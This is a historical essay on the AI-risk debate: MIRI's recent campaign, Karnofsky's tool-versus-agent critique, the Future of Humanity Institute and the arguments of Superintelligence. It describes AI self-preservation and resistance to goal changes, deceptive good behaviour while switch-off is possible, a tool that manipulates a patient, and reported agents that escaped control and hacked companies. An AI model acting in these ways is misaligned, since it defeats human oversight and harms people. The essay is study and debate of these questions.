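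The main product of the new strategy was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was published on 16 September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the first part as giving the basic case that AI is dangerous, the second as telling a story of how disaster might happen, and the third as discussing what to do. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* explains Yudkowsky and Soares's change of career much as MIRI does, saying that after decades of research they had come to believe their work would be too little, too late.

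Much of the debate over the book is about whether its argument still fits the technology. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had for years doubted that neural networks had much potential and had imagined that people would write AI by hand. The technology turned out to be completely different, yet he and Soares reached the same conclusions as before. Collier also suggested that the change might weaken their case, since today's systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking.

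The MIRI employee who had defended its research record replied that the argument never depended on the type of AI. Of all the possible systems powerful enough to transform the world, the employee argued, only a tiny fraction would care about human flourishing, and people would struggle to build one of those even if they fully understood the machine. They don't understand neural networks, which makes the task harder. Another reader objected that this defends a weaker claim than the one in the title. Even if it is very hard to make a superintelligence safe, the reader argued, it doesn't follow that everyone dies, because the system might bargain with people, or have no goals of its own and work as a tool.

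The objection is strong. An argument about every possible design can show that most designs are dangerous, but developers do not choose designs at random, and the chance that they will choose a dangerous one depends on how they train their systems and what those systems learn. MIRI has tried to answer this by citing deception and hacking by recent models as the sort of behaviour it had long predicted. These cases support the claim that current training methods are unreliable more than they support the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

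*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe applications. The treaty would do this mainly by capping the computation anyone may use to train a model, and also by restricting certain kinds of research. The team drafted it to show that a halt is feasible. They had earlier compared four ways governments might respond to AI, and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

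To pay for this work, MIRI (2025) ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It told donors that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. This simplifies the history considerably, since by Muehlhauser's account outreach took up most of its effort from 2006 to early 2013.

The campaign has reached places the old institute never did. MIRI (2026) reported that by March 2026 Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book at a congressional hearing, and Yudkowsky and Soares had helped to brief Senator Bernie Sanders. In June MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a news service that also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that readers who come for these subjects will become more open to its views on extinction (*Announcing: AI StopWatch*, 2026). The approach resembles what Muehlhauser had learned in 2013 about leading people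 to the subject indirectly, but MIRI once wanted a few readers who reasoned well and now wants as many as it can get.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) looks back on a summer in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's control, reached the internet and hacked other companies. In a recent memo, MIRI warns that people may soon be unable to switch off a rogue AI agent, because such agents will be able to support themselves outside human control. In another memo, it collects statements by Chinese officials as evidence that China would be willing to negotiate.

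In November, MIRI also launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a video for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. Bourgon explained that the public had never agreed to the risks that AI companies were taking. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but doubted that it would persuade anyone new, because the video never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill people. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and might not need the explanation.

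## GiveWell's criticism of the Singularity Institute and the funding that followed

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was the Singularity Institute's most influential early critic. In 2012 he advised donors not to give it money. Five years later Open Philanthropy, the funder he then led, was aiming to cover about half of the institute's budget.

Karnofsky first heard the institute's ideas in 2007. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled finding the subject fascinating but feeling unqualified to judge it. So he looked at who else took it seriously. Almost nobody with relevant expertise did, and he assumed that the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to give. He was also put off by the belief of some of the institute's staff that they might build an AGI well ahead of everyone else.

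In June 2010 GiveWell published Karnofsky's view that AI carried enormous risks, that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, and that the institute was still not a strong choice for a donor (GiveWell, 2010). The next year GiveWell started GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any kind of giving, and more of GiveWell's followers began to ask about the institute. Karnofsky called Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, and asked whether it had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI safe. Tallinn replied that he knew little about the institute's research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

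In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (May 2012) explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He posted it only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and commented that the complaints were either correct or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained.

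### A Friendly AI that nobody can test

Karnofsky put the chance of a disaster at more than 90% if the institute switched on a machine far more powerful than humanity, using goals it had worked out for a Friendly AI. His estimate assumed that the institute had a formal argument that the goals were safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument.

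Karnofsky borrowed a comparison with cryptography from Wei Dai, a LessWrong member. Cryptographers have been proving systems secure for decades, and they still find mistakes in the proofs or gaps in the definitions of "secure". Karnofsky also thought the programmers might faithfully build in values that turn out to be catastrophic. Or the values might be fine, but the AI's picture of the world might be wrong in a way that shows up only after it has greatly changed its surroundings. By the institute's own reasoning, one small error of this kind would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He thought complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them.

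Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, agreed that a proof guarantees very little. He said it might show that an AI keeps its goals as it rewrites itself, but that most goals that sound acceptable would still kill everyone. He claimed that an AI would certainly fail without such a proof and might work with one. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many excellent people would miss something. He considered human values complicated but not infinitely so, and said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong. One commenter was more worried, noting that hackers had just broken into Google's Chrome browser, which doesn't modify itself, by chaining together 14 bugs.

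Karnofsky argued that there would be a penalty for guessing wrong, so Yudkowsky's reply did not really address his argument. Yudkowsky's view later became bleaker than Karnofsky's estimate.

Muehlhauser's better answer was that if catastrophe is otherwise certain, lowering its chance to 90% would be an extraordinary achievement. Karnofsky's estimate of a 90% chance of failure counts against the institute only if somebody has a safer way to build AI, and Karnofsky thought he had one.

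### Google Maps as a model for AI

Google Maps plans routes far better than most people can. It considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool, and software that acts on its conclusions an agent. Both start with the same step:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D.

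They differ in what comes next:

- Tool: summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions would score well.
- Agent: carry out A.

Neither of the tool's steps involves persuading the user to accept its advice. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. Programmers can usually choose between the two versions. IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best guesses with a score for each.

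Karnofsky thought people should expect an AGI to work in the same way. They could then ask such an AGI how to make an agent safe and test its proposals, which might make all earlier theory about Friendly AI redundant. The institute had discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but it pictured them as agents with goals, which people would have to lock in a box or carefully design to be helpful. Karnofsky argued that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by assuming that AGI would be an agent, and that its work would probably raise the risk of extinction if it affected the risk at all.

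Karnofsky expected people to reply that a self-improving AI must be an agent, and he answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. He also addressed the worry that a tool would need to act to collect data, replying that it could tell its users what data it needed and let them decide. Others had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He thought a team that reckless would not slow down to use the institute's theory either, so he saw the remedy as security to stop people from launching such a system.

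Yudkowsky thought that most of the difficulty of making AI safe was already present in the phrase "calculate which action" in Karnofsky's short description. In the conversation with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a program that checks every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and no machine could check every option in a harder problem, so the program needs some way of finding promising plans. It took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

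The summary for the user is no simpler. The full explanation of a chess computer's move is a search through billions of sequences. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, and nobody would be able to check the prediction. Programmers could require the program to give plans that its users understand, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will unavoidably die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

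Yudkowsky also denied that tool AI was the obvious default. I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had not proposed it, and most software doesn't make suggestions to people. A car applies stability control without waiting for the driver's approval, because the driver would be too slow.

Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise in the comments. He suggested computing a plan with the equation for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A fixed procedure with no goals of its own would then print the plan and answer questions about it. People would keep adjusting the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals refer only to its own sense data. Nobody knew how to give a system like AIXI a goal about the outside world, even in a very simple simulated one, so its plan would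 not be aimed at what people wanted.

This is a good reply about AIXI, but it works less well against tools in general. Google Maps gives useful routes without solving Yudkowsky's problem, because its programmers decided in advance what its data refers to. Yudkowsky's example of the patient also requires a program that chooses its words by their results, which Karnofsky had tried to rule out. But Karnofsky had not shown that a fixed procedure could explain a plan too complicated for people to follow. Muehlhauser raised the more practical difficulty that people have an incentive to build agents because agents are powerful. Even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh may build an agent.

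### A scenario with too many parts

Karnofsky also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. He believed the institute's theory mattered only if AI jumped suddenly to general intelligence. He expected specialised programs to keep overtaking people in one field after another, and perhaps to change the world so much that earlier theory became useless. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet. Intelligence and friendliness might also be hard to separate. Apple could judge how clever its assistant Siri was only by how much it helped people, so a successful AI project might produce both together.

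Muehlhauser answered that the case for the institute didn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do things people like, and that research now can improve the odds of a good outcome. The institute wanted specialists who could work out, among other things, which research would still be useful as AI changed.

That argument needs fewer assumptions, and it has held up well. But it supports funding AI safety research in general, and gives little reason to fund the proofs about self-improving agents that MIRI chose to work on in 2013. Karnofsky was right to doubt that such early theory would fit the machines people eventually built, but wrong to expect that the goals of AI systems would stop being a distinct concern.

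He conceded that people had already discussed whether AGI was near, how powerful it would be, and whether it would attack humanity or bargain with it. He observed that humans are vastly cleverer than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them, but haven't managed it and might prefer to make a deal if mosquitoes could keep one. He would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only doubts.

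### The institute's competence

Karnofsky had never seen the institute answer his main objections clearly, though explaining the danger of AI was one of its chief aims. It had few impressive endorsements, and its two best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with it when he heard them speak. It hadn't tested itself on anything outsiders could measure, such as a commercial invention. Most of its effort seemed to go into LessWrong posts and rationality training instead of AI.

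Karnofsky was especially unconvinced that the staff were more rational than other people. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences and enjoyed them, but he thought writing good essays about rationality no more proved that someone was rational than writing good essays about basketball proved that they could play. Believing themselves more rational might also do harm if it led the staff to blame critics' poor reasoning instead of improving their own arguments. He also cited the embezzlement discovered in 2009, which came to 22% of that year's budget.

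Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He said that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements and that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. He thought that they, including himself, had overestimated their own rationality. When he became director and telephoned the institute's advisors, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He said the institute had concentrated on building a movement because it lacked the money and the recruits for a research team. It had won court judgments against two former employees over the theft and recovered several thousand dollars, and at least three people now checked the accounts.

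Karnofsky recommended that people who cared about existential risk put their money into a fund and wait for a better organisation. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the Singularity Institute, which already had donors and experience. Karnofsky had a generally good impression of its new leadership, and later judged that MIRI had improved considerably.

### "Even a tiny chance"

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak, because the stakes were so high that a tiny probability of success was enough. He considered this a form of "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a problem in which a stranger demands a few dollars and promises an enormous benefit in return. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can name a benefit so large that someone who simply multiplies probabilities by payoffs will hand over the money.

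Karnofsky's alternative, set out on the GiveWell blog in August 2011, was to combine each estimate with what one already believes about charities in general. In the simplest version, both the prior belief and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve. Let *m* be the typical charity's value and *s* the spread around it, and let *e* be the new estimate and *t* its likely error. The adjusted estimate is then

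(*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²).

Suppose charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a spread of 1. A careful study finds that charity A does 10 units, with a likely error of 1. The adjusted figure is (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5. A rough calculation finds that charity B does 1,000 units, with a likely error of 1,000. Its adjusted figure is about 1.001, so the estimate should barely change anyone's view of charity B.

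The result depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, which makes a charity a thousand times better than average practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. If a few such charities exist, the adjustment should be much smaller. The method is still a good reason to distrust Bostrom's kind of multiplication when nobody has checked the inputs.

Karnofsky and the institute disagreed less about arguments from tiny probabilities than he had long supposed. Yudkowsky and other leading figures there also rejected such arguments, as Karnofsky noted in his post. A January 2014 meeting, summarised in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), helped persuade him that key people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute generally expected to defend much higher probabilities, sometimes at least 1% and sometimes at least 10%.

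### Designing safety in, or training and testing

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky and two friends met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about MIRI's strategy. The friends, both at Stanford, were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who now runs the AI company Anthropic. The agreed summary from MIRI (2014) lists twelve disagreements, and the most important was about how to make a powerful AI safe.

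In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing an AGI project a set of results at the last minute that would make its machine safe. He said the builders would have to design for safety from the ground up. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers build very differently from software that only has to work. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

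Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it. Amodei gave the example of image-recognition programs, which nobody designs with safety in mind and whose workings nobody fully understands. He doubted that containing such a program would make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky was mostly content with using statistical learning for perception, but he feared using it for the parts of a system that choose actions, and especially for those that rewrite the system itself.

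If an AI has behaved well in 10,000 tests, and the next case is drawn at random from the same kind of situation, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 3 in 10,000. Yudkowsky accepted such statistical guarantees, but he thought that becoming superintelligent would put an AI in a different kind of situation. He imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, so its programmers misunderstand its goal. Later it becomes able to manufacture smiling faces directly, and it fills the universe with them.

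Steinhardt and Amodei thought this sounded like a very badly made AI. The world changes all the time, and they expected a system that couldn't cope with change to fail long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with false beliefs, such as that things fall upwards, would soon run into trouble, but that nothing in the world would correct an AI with the wrong goals. Steinhardt agreed that facts alone could not tell a machine what to value, but pointed out that researchers were already inferring goals from the way an expert drives a car. Yudkowsky predicted that in 30 years nobody would be working on the general problem.

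Karnofsky wanted to leave the hard philosophical questions until people had better AI to experiment on. Yudkowsky worried that there might not be time by then. He also imagined people asking a tool AI to design a facility to help cure malaria. The design would include a small new AI, labelled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the people who approved it would not understand what it was. Amodei replied that they could ask the tool what it expected to happen with and without that part. To him, the "linchpin" of the debate seemed to be how far people could see into such a system. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he feared, transparency would be the likely reason.

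Steinhardt and Amodei have proved more accurate than Yudkowsky about how people would build AI. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Companies now train large neural networks, correct their behaviour with more training, and test the results. Many people also work on how to give such systems the right goals, long before Yudkowsky's 30 years are up. But the inner workings of neural networks turned out to be very hard to understand, which is a bad sign by the more optimistic side's own standard. Good behaviour in tests is also still weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

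### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's 2012 argument relied on the idea that experts had unstated reasons for ignoring the institute, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly had no particular counterargument, but weren't interested in the subject or were afraid of looking unserious if they talked about it.

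GiveWell began a brief investigation of the risks in January 2014. The next month it interviewed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, with Steinhardt taking part (GiveWell 2014). Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received much praise, and Russell publicly agreed that there was a problem. The critics' arguments didn't impress Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

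He also had technical reasons. Two methods were becoming popular: deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Reinforcement learning might make it easier to build an agent than a tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard for programmers to see how a system reached its conclusions, which he had assumed they could generally do. He still thought tools had some potential, but less than he had previously thought.

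By 2015 Karnofsky believed that no established field was expert in these risks, and that nobody had clearly done more thinking about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He briefly wondered whether the new attention meant the cause no longer needed Open Philanthropy's money. After helping fund a round of AI grants that year and commissioning a survey of the field, he concluded in 2016 that the cause was an outstanding opportunity.

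Much of this evidence was social. In 2012 Karnofsky had treated the experts' silence as a sign that MIRI was wrong, but by 2015 he took their failure to refute Bostrom as a sign that MIRI might be right. He was probably closer to the truth the second time, because he had talked to some of the experts by then, but people who haven't studied a question are a poor guide either way. He admitted that his social circle had played a minor part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute.

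### The 2016 review and the grants to MIRI

Karnofsky accepted that AI was dangerous, but that did not commit him to funding MIRI's mathematical research. In 2016 Beckstead led an unusually thorough investigation of that research. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially good. It favoured work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. Four of the results were about giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about a system that reasons reliably about computations like its own.

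Open Philanthropy's technical advisors were Steinhardt, Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, and two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were also outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet published the fifth result, logical induction, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, heard about it in person. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme as a whole.

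The reviewers generally found the work technically difficult but unimpressive, except for one paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisors doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

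The review process had some weaknesses. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, so their reaction is weaker evidence than it seems. MIRI's best result had no outside review. Steinhardt and Amodei had already argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, while Christiano, the most favourable advisor, had worked with MIRI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. Even so, the advisors' doubts about its use with deep learning have held up.

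Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, and explained that one could make a case for any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It was unsure of its verdict and wanted a variety of approaches in a very small field. MIRI had written about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and the advisors agreed that it deserved some money for that. Tallinn had singled out much the same contribution in 2011. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

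Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it. If so, MIRI had made it harder to recruit the people best placed to reduce the danger, even though it had done the most to publicise it.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence came from a highly regarded expert in machine learning, also interested in safety, who had reviewed the logical induction result and thought very well of it. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Most of its advisors' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it now thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that it would prove extremely valuable.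 This was a lot of money to bet on an unlikely success, largely on the strength of one review. But it differed from the kind of bet Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, because a qualified person had examined the work and found a reason for hope.

### Tools that became agents

The chatbots released to the public in the early 2020s were much like Karnofsky's tools. They could explain a contract or plan a holiday, and the user then decided what to do. This confirmed his expectation that a system could have broad abilities without acting in the world by itself.

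Developers then found it fairly easy to turn them into agents. A developer connects the model to a program that carries out the actions it proposes, such as opening a web page, and reports the results back so that the model can choose the next step. This replaces the tool's second step with the agent's. Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate the two steps. He took this as a reason to expect tools, but it also made agents easy to build for anyone who had a good tool.

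By late 2026 such agents were consumer products. In December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's accounts without waiting for an instruction each time. People want this because, as Yudkowsky argued in 2012, asking a person to approve every step is often too slow to be worth it. Muehlhauser was also right about the incentives. Today's agents come from ordinary companies with paying customers, whereas Karnofsky had imagined that only a reckless, power-seeking team would release an AGI as an agent. These companies also employ safety researchers who can use work on making agents safe.

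Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer has held up better than his forecast. The AI agents that escaped OpenAI's control in the summer of 2026 were able to hack other companies because they could act without a person. A system that only printed its plans would have needed someone to carry them out. But people often follow advice they can't check, such as when they run a chatbot's code without understanding it, and their approval then gives little protection. A neural network also doesn't come with the readable list of options and scores that Karnofsky wanted tools to display. If someone asks it to explain a choice, it generates more output, which may not describe how it made the choice.

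Both men had pictured an AI that maximises a parameter its programmers wrote down, but nobody can point to such a parameter in a trained neural network. Companies have released many weak agents before stronger ones, which gives people some of the practical experience that Karnofsky thought any safe design would need. A developer can still make an agent stop and ask before it spends money or sends a message, but each question takes the user's time, so there will always be some pressure to remove these checks.

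## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

The Singularity Institute worked outside universities and had trouble getting academics to listen. Nick Bostrom already had a post at Oxford, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute within the university's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute gave researchers concerned about AI a respectable academic base, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) there, the book that did most to spread that concern. The institute spent its last years in a dispute with the faculty, which ended when Oxford closed it in April 2024.

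### James Martin's gift

The money to start the institute came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books and thought the twenty-first century would determine whether humanity thrived or failed. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and put his case to the university's fundraisers. Staff later told a story in which Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner and persuaded him. When the journalist Tom Ough asked about it for *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom could no longer remember which dinner was which. A small part of the gift was enough to pay a few people for three years.

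One of the first people Bostrom hired was Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and fellow member of the Extropians mailing list. Sandberg stayed until the institute closed and then wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which he warns is not impartial. In the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Oxford gave them a standing that a new charity would have lacked, and Bostrom made sure they didn't have to teach. But they had to produce papers that other academics would recognise, and faculty members from outside the institute sat on the panels that appointed staff. University rules made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so Bostrom offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them.

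Until 2016, about 60% of the institute's money came from the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums Sandberg lists add up to a little over £4 million in about eleven years. Much of the money came with conditions. Amlin wanted to know whether relying on the same few catastrophe models exposed insurers to the same mistake. The institute worked on this from 2013 and produced a scoring system for such risks in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit.

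The first large grant, from the European Union, ran from 2006 to 2008 and paid for research on the ethics of human enhancement, especially drugs and other methods that might improve memory or attention. Some of this work was good philosophy. In their "reversal test", Bostrom and Toby Ord ask people who believe that raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present level happens to be the best, and may simply be attached to the way things are.

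The institute published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, a large number for such a small staff. Some outsiders thought the institute lacked focus. A LessWrong commenter, whom Sandberg quotes, blamed the shortage of unrestricted money. The commenter argued that the staff had to seek academic grants and do less relevant work to get them, and that it would be unfortunate if private donors then held that work against them.

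### Opening topics and handing them on

Bostrom wanted the institute to find important subjects that fell outside the existing academic disciplines. Its staff would show that one could prove something worthwhile about such a subject, bring together the few people interested in it, write a research agenda and recruit newcomers. Once the subject could survive elsewhere, they would move on.

In May 2007 the institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail to reproduce its mind. The next year Sandberg and Bostrom published a "roadmap" of the scanning, modelling and computing power it would require. Most later progress came from neuroscientists and microscope designers elsewhere. By about 2010 the debate over human enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and the institute largely dropped the subject because AI and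 existential risk seemed more urgent.

The institute's research often began with a simple argument that had a surprising result. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described a problem they named the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that ten laboratories each discover how to make a dangerous virus, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The method can get out even if all ten mean well and nine judge correctly. The remedy is for each laboratory to defer to the group's judgement, or for all of them to set up a body that decides for everyone.

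Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She thought it wrong to treat dangers such as AI, disease and climate change separately, because the same institutions and incentives help to produce all of them. Staff usually answered that a small group was unlikely to get quick results by studying such underlying causes. Leaving those causes aside is reasonable if somebody else studies them. But a method that rewards short, clever arguments tends to neglect political questions, because such arguments can settle few of them.

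### How a chapter became a book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became its own research project. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference specifically about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, and circulated an early manuscript there. One of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new.

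The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety. Armstrong studied, among other things, how to make an AI indifferent to being switched off. He proposed adjusting its rewards so that it expects to do equally well either way and has no reason to resist. He later co-wrote a paper with Yudkowsky and others at MIRI on similar problems. Dewey moved to Open Philanthropy, where he helped review MIRI's research in 2016.

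*Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough raises the possibility that people like Altman might have been less alert to the power of AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. A book that persuades readers a technology could decide the future will interest people who want to build that technology as well as people who want to be careful with it.

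### The argument of *Superintelligence*

The book ranges widely, but its central argument has six steps:

1. People will probably build machines that match human intelligence, and such machines may soon become superintelligent.
2. The first superintelligence may get so far ahead that nobody can stop it.
3. A machine can be extremely intelligent and want almost anything.
4. Whatever it wants, it will probably have reasons to protect itself and gather resources.
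5. Tests on a weaker version may not reveal the danger, because a clever system has reason to behave well while people can still switch it off.
6. So unless somebody works out beforehand how to control such a machine, the likely result is an existential catastrophe.

For the first step, Bostrom restated Good's intelligence explosion as a fraction. A system's rate of improvement equals the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard each further improvement is. Once the system does most of the work itself, every improvement also increases the numerator. Whether an explosion follows still depends on how fast the difficulty rises, which Good's argument had left open. Bostrom thought intelligence was more likely to grow quickly than slowly, but this was a judgement, because nobody had measured the difficulty.

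The second step depends on how that speed compares with the gap between competitors. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to take complete control of the world. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If an AI took ten years to go from human level to superintelligence, a rival project with the same four-year lag would have time to catch up or interfere, but if it took a week, even a rival one month behind would be too late.

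Robin Hanson, a research associate of the institute, had long expected improvements in AI to spread through the whole economy rather than accumulate in one project. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Ough that AI now seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over. He thought it a little harsh to call Bostrom's forecast a mistake, since Bostrom made it when there was little AI and the technology could still change direction. Several companies now have systems of similar ability, which is consistent with Baum's view. Bostrom did discuss a world with many superintelligent systems and thought it could also end badly, for instance if competition eliminated everything people value. That danger would be more gradual, though, and people would have more chances to correct it.

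The third step is the "orthogonality thesis", which Bostrom had published in a 2012 paper and Armstrong defended the next year. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could be brilliant at physics and politics and use both to turn the Earth, and then other parts of space, into paperclip factories.

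Bostrom argued that even if there are moral truths and the machine knows them all, the knowledge need not move it to act. He was answering a common feeling that a mind so clever would see how pointless its goal is. Yudkowsky had believed something similar when he founded the Singularity Institute. Bostrom's argument seems right, but like MIRI's argument about all possible designs, it doesn't settle which goals developers are likely to produce. Bostrom thought they might easily end up with a crude goal, because "make paperclips" is so much easier to write in code than "make people flourish". Systems trained on human writing don't have that difficulty, since they learn rather well what people mean by flourishing, but it remains an open question whether they come to care about it.

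In the fourth step, "instrumental convergence", Bostrom developed an idea that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published in 2008. Machines with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, just as a politician and a cancer researcher could both use more money. A machine would have a reason to stay on, because it achieves nothing when switched off. It would also have a reason to prevent people from changing its goal, because the old goal would then probably go unmet. It would also seek more knowledge, better technology, and more energy and materials.

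Bostrom argued that even a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might not limit what a machine does. The machine could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so if its only goal is to maximise the probability that there are a million, it will keep building better instruments to check. Telling it to stop at 95% certainty would permit a modest plan but, Bostrom argued, would not rule out an extravagant one. This second argument is weaker, because a machine that needs only 95% certainty has no particular reason to prefer the extravagant plan.

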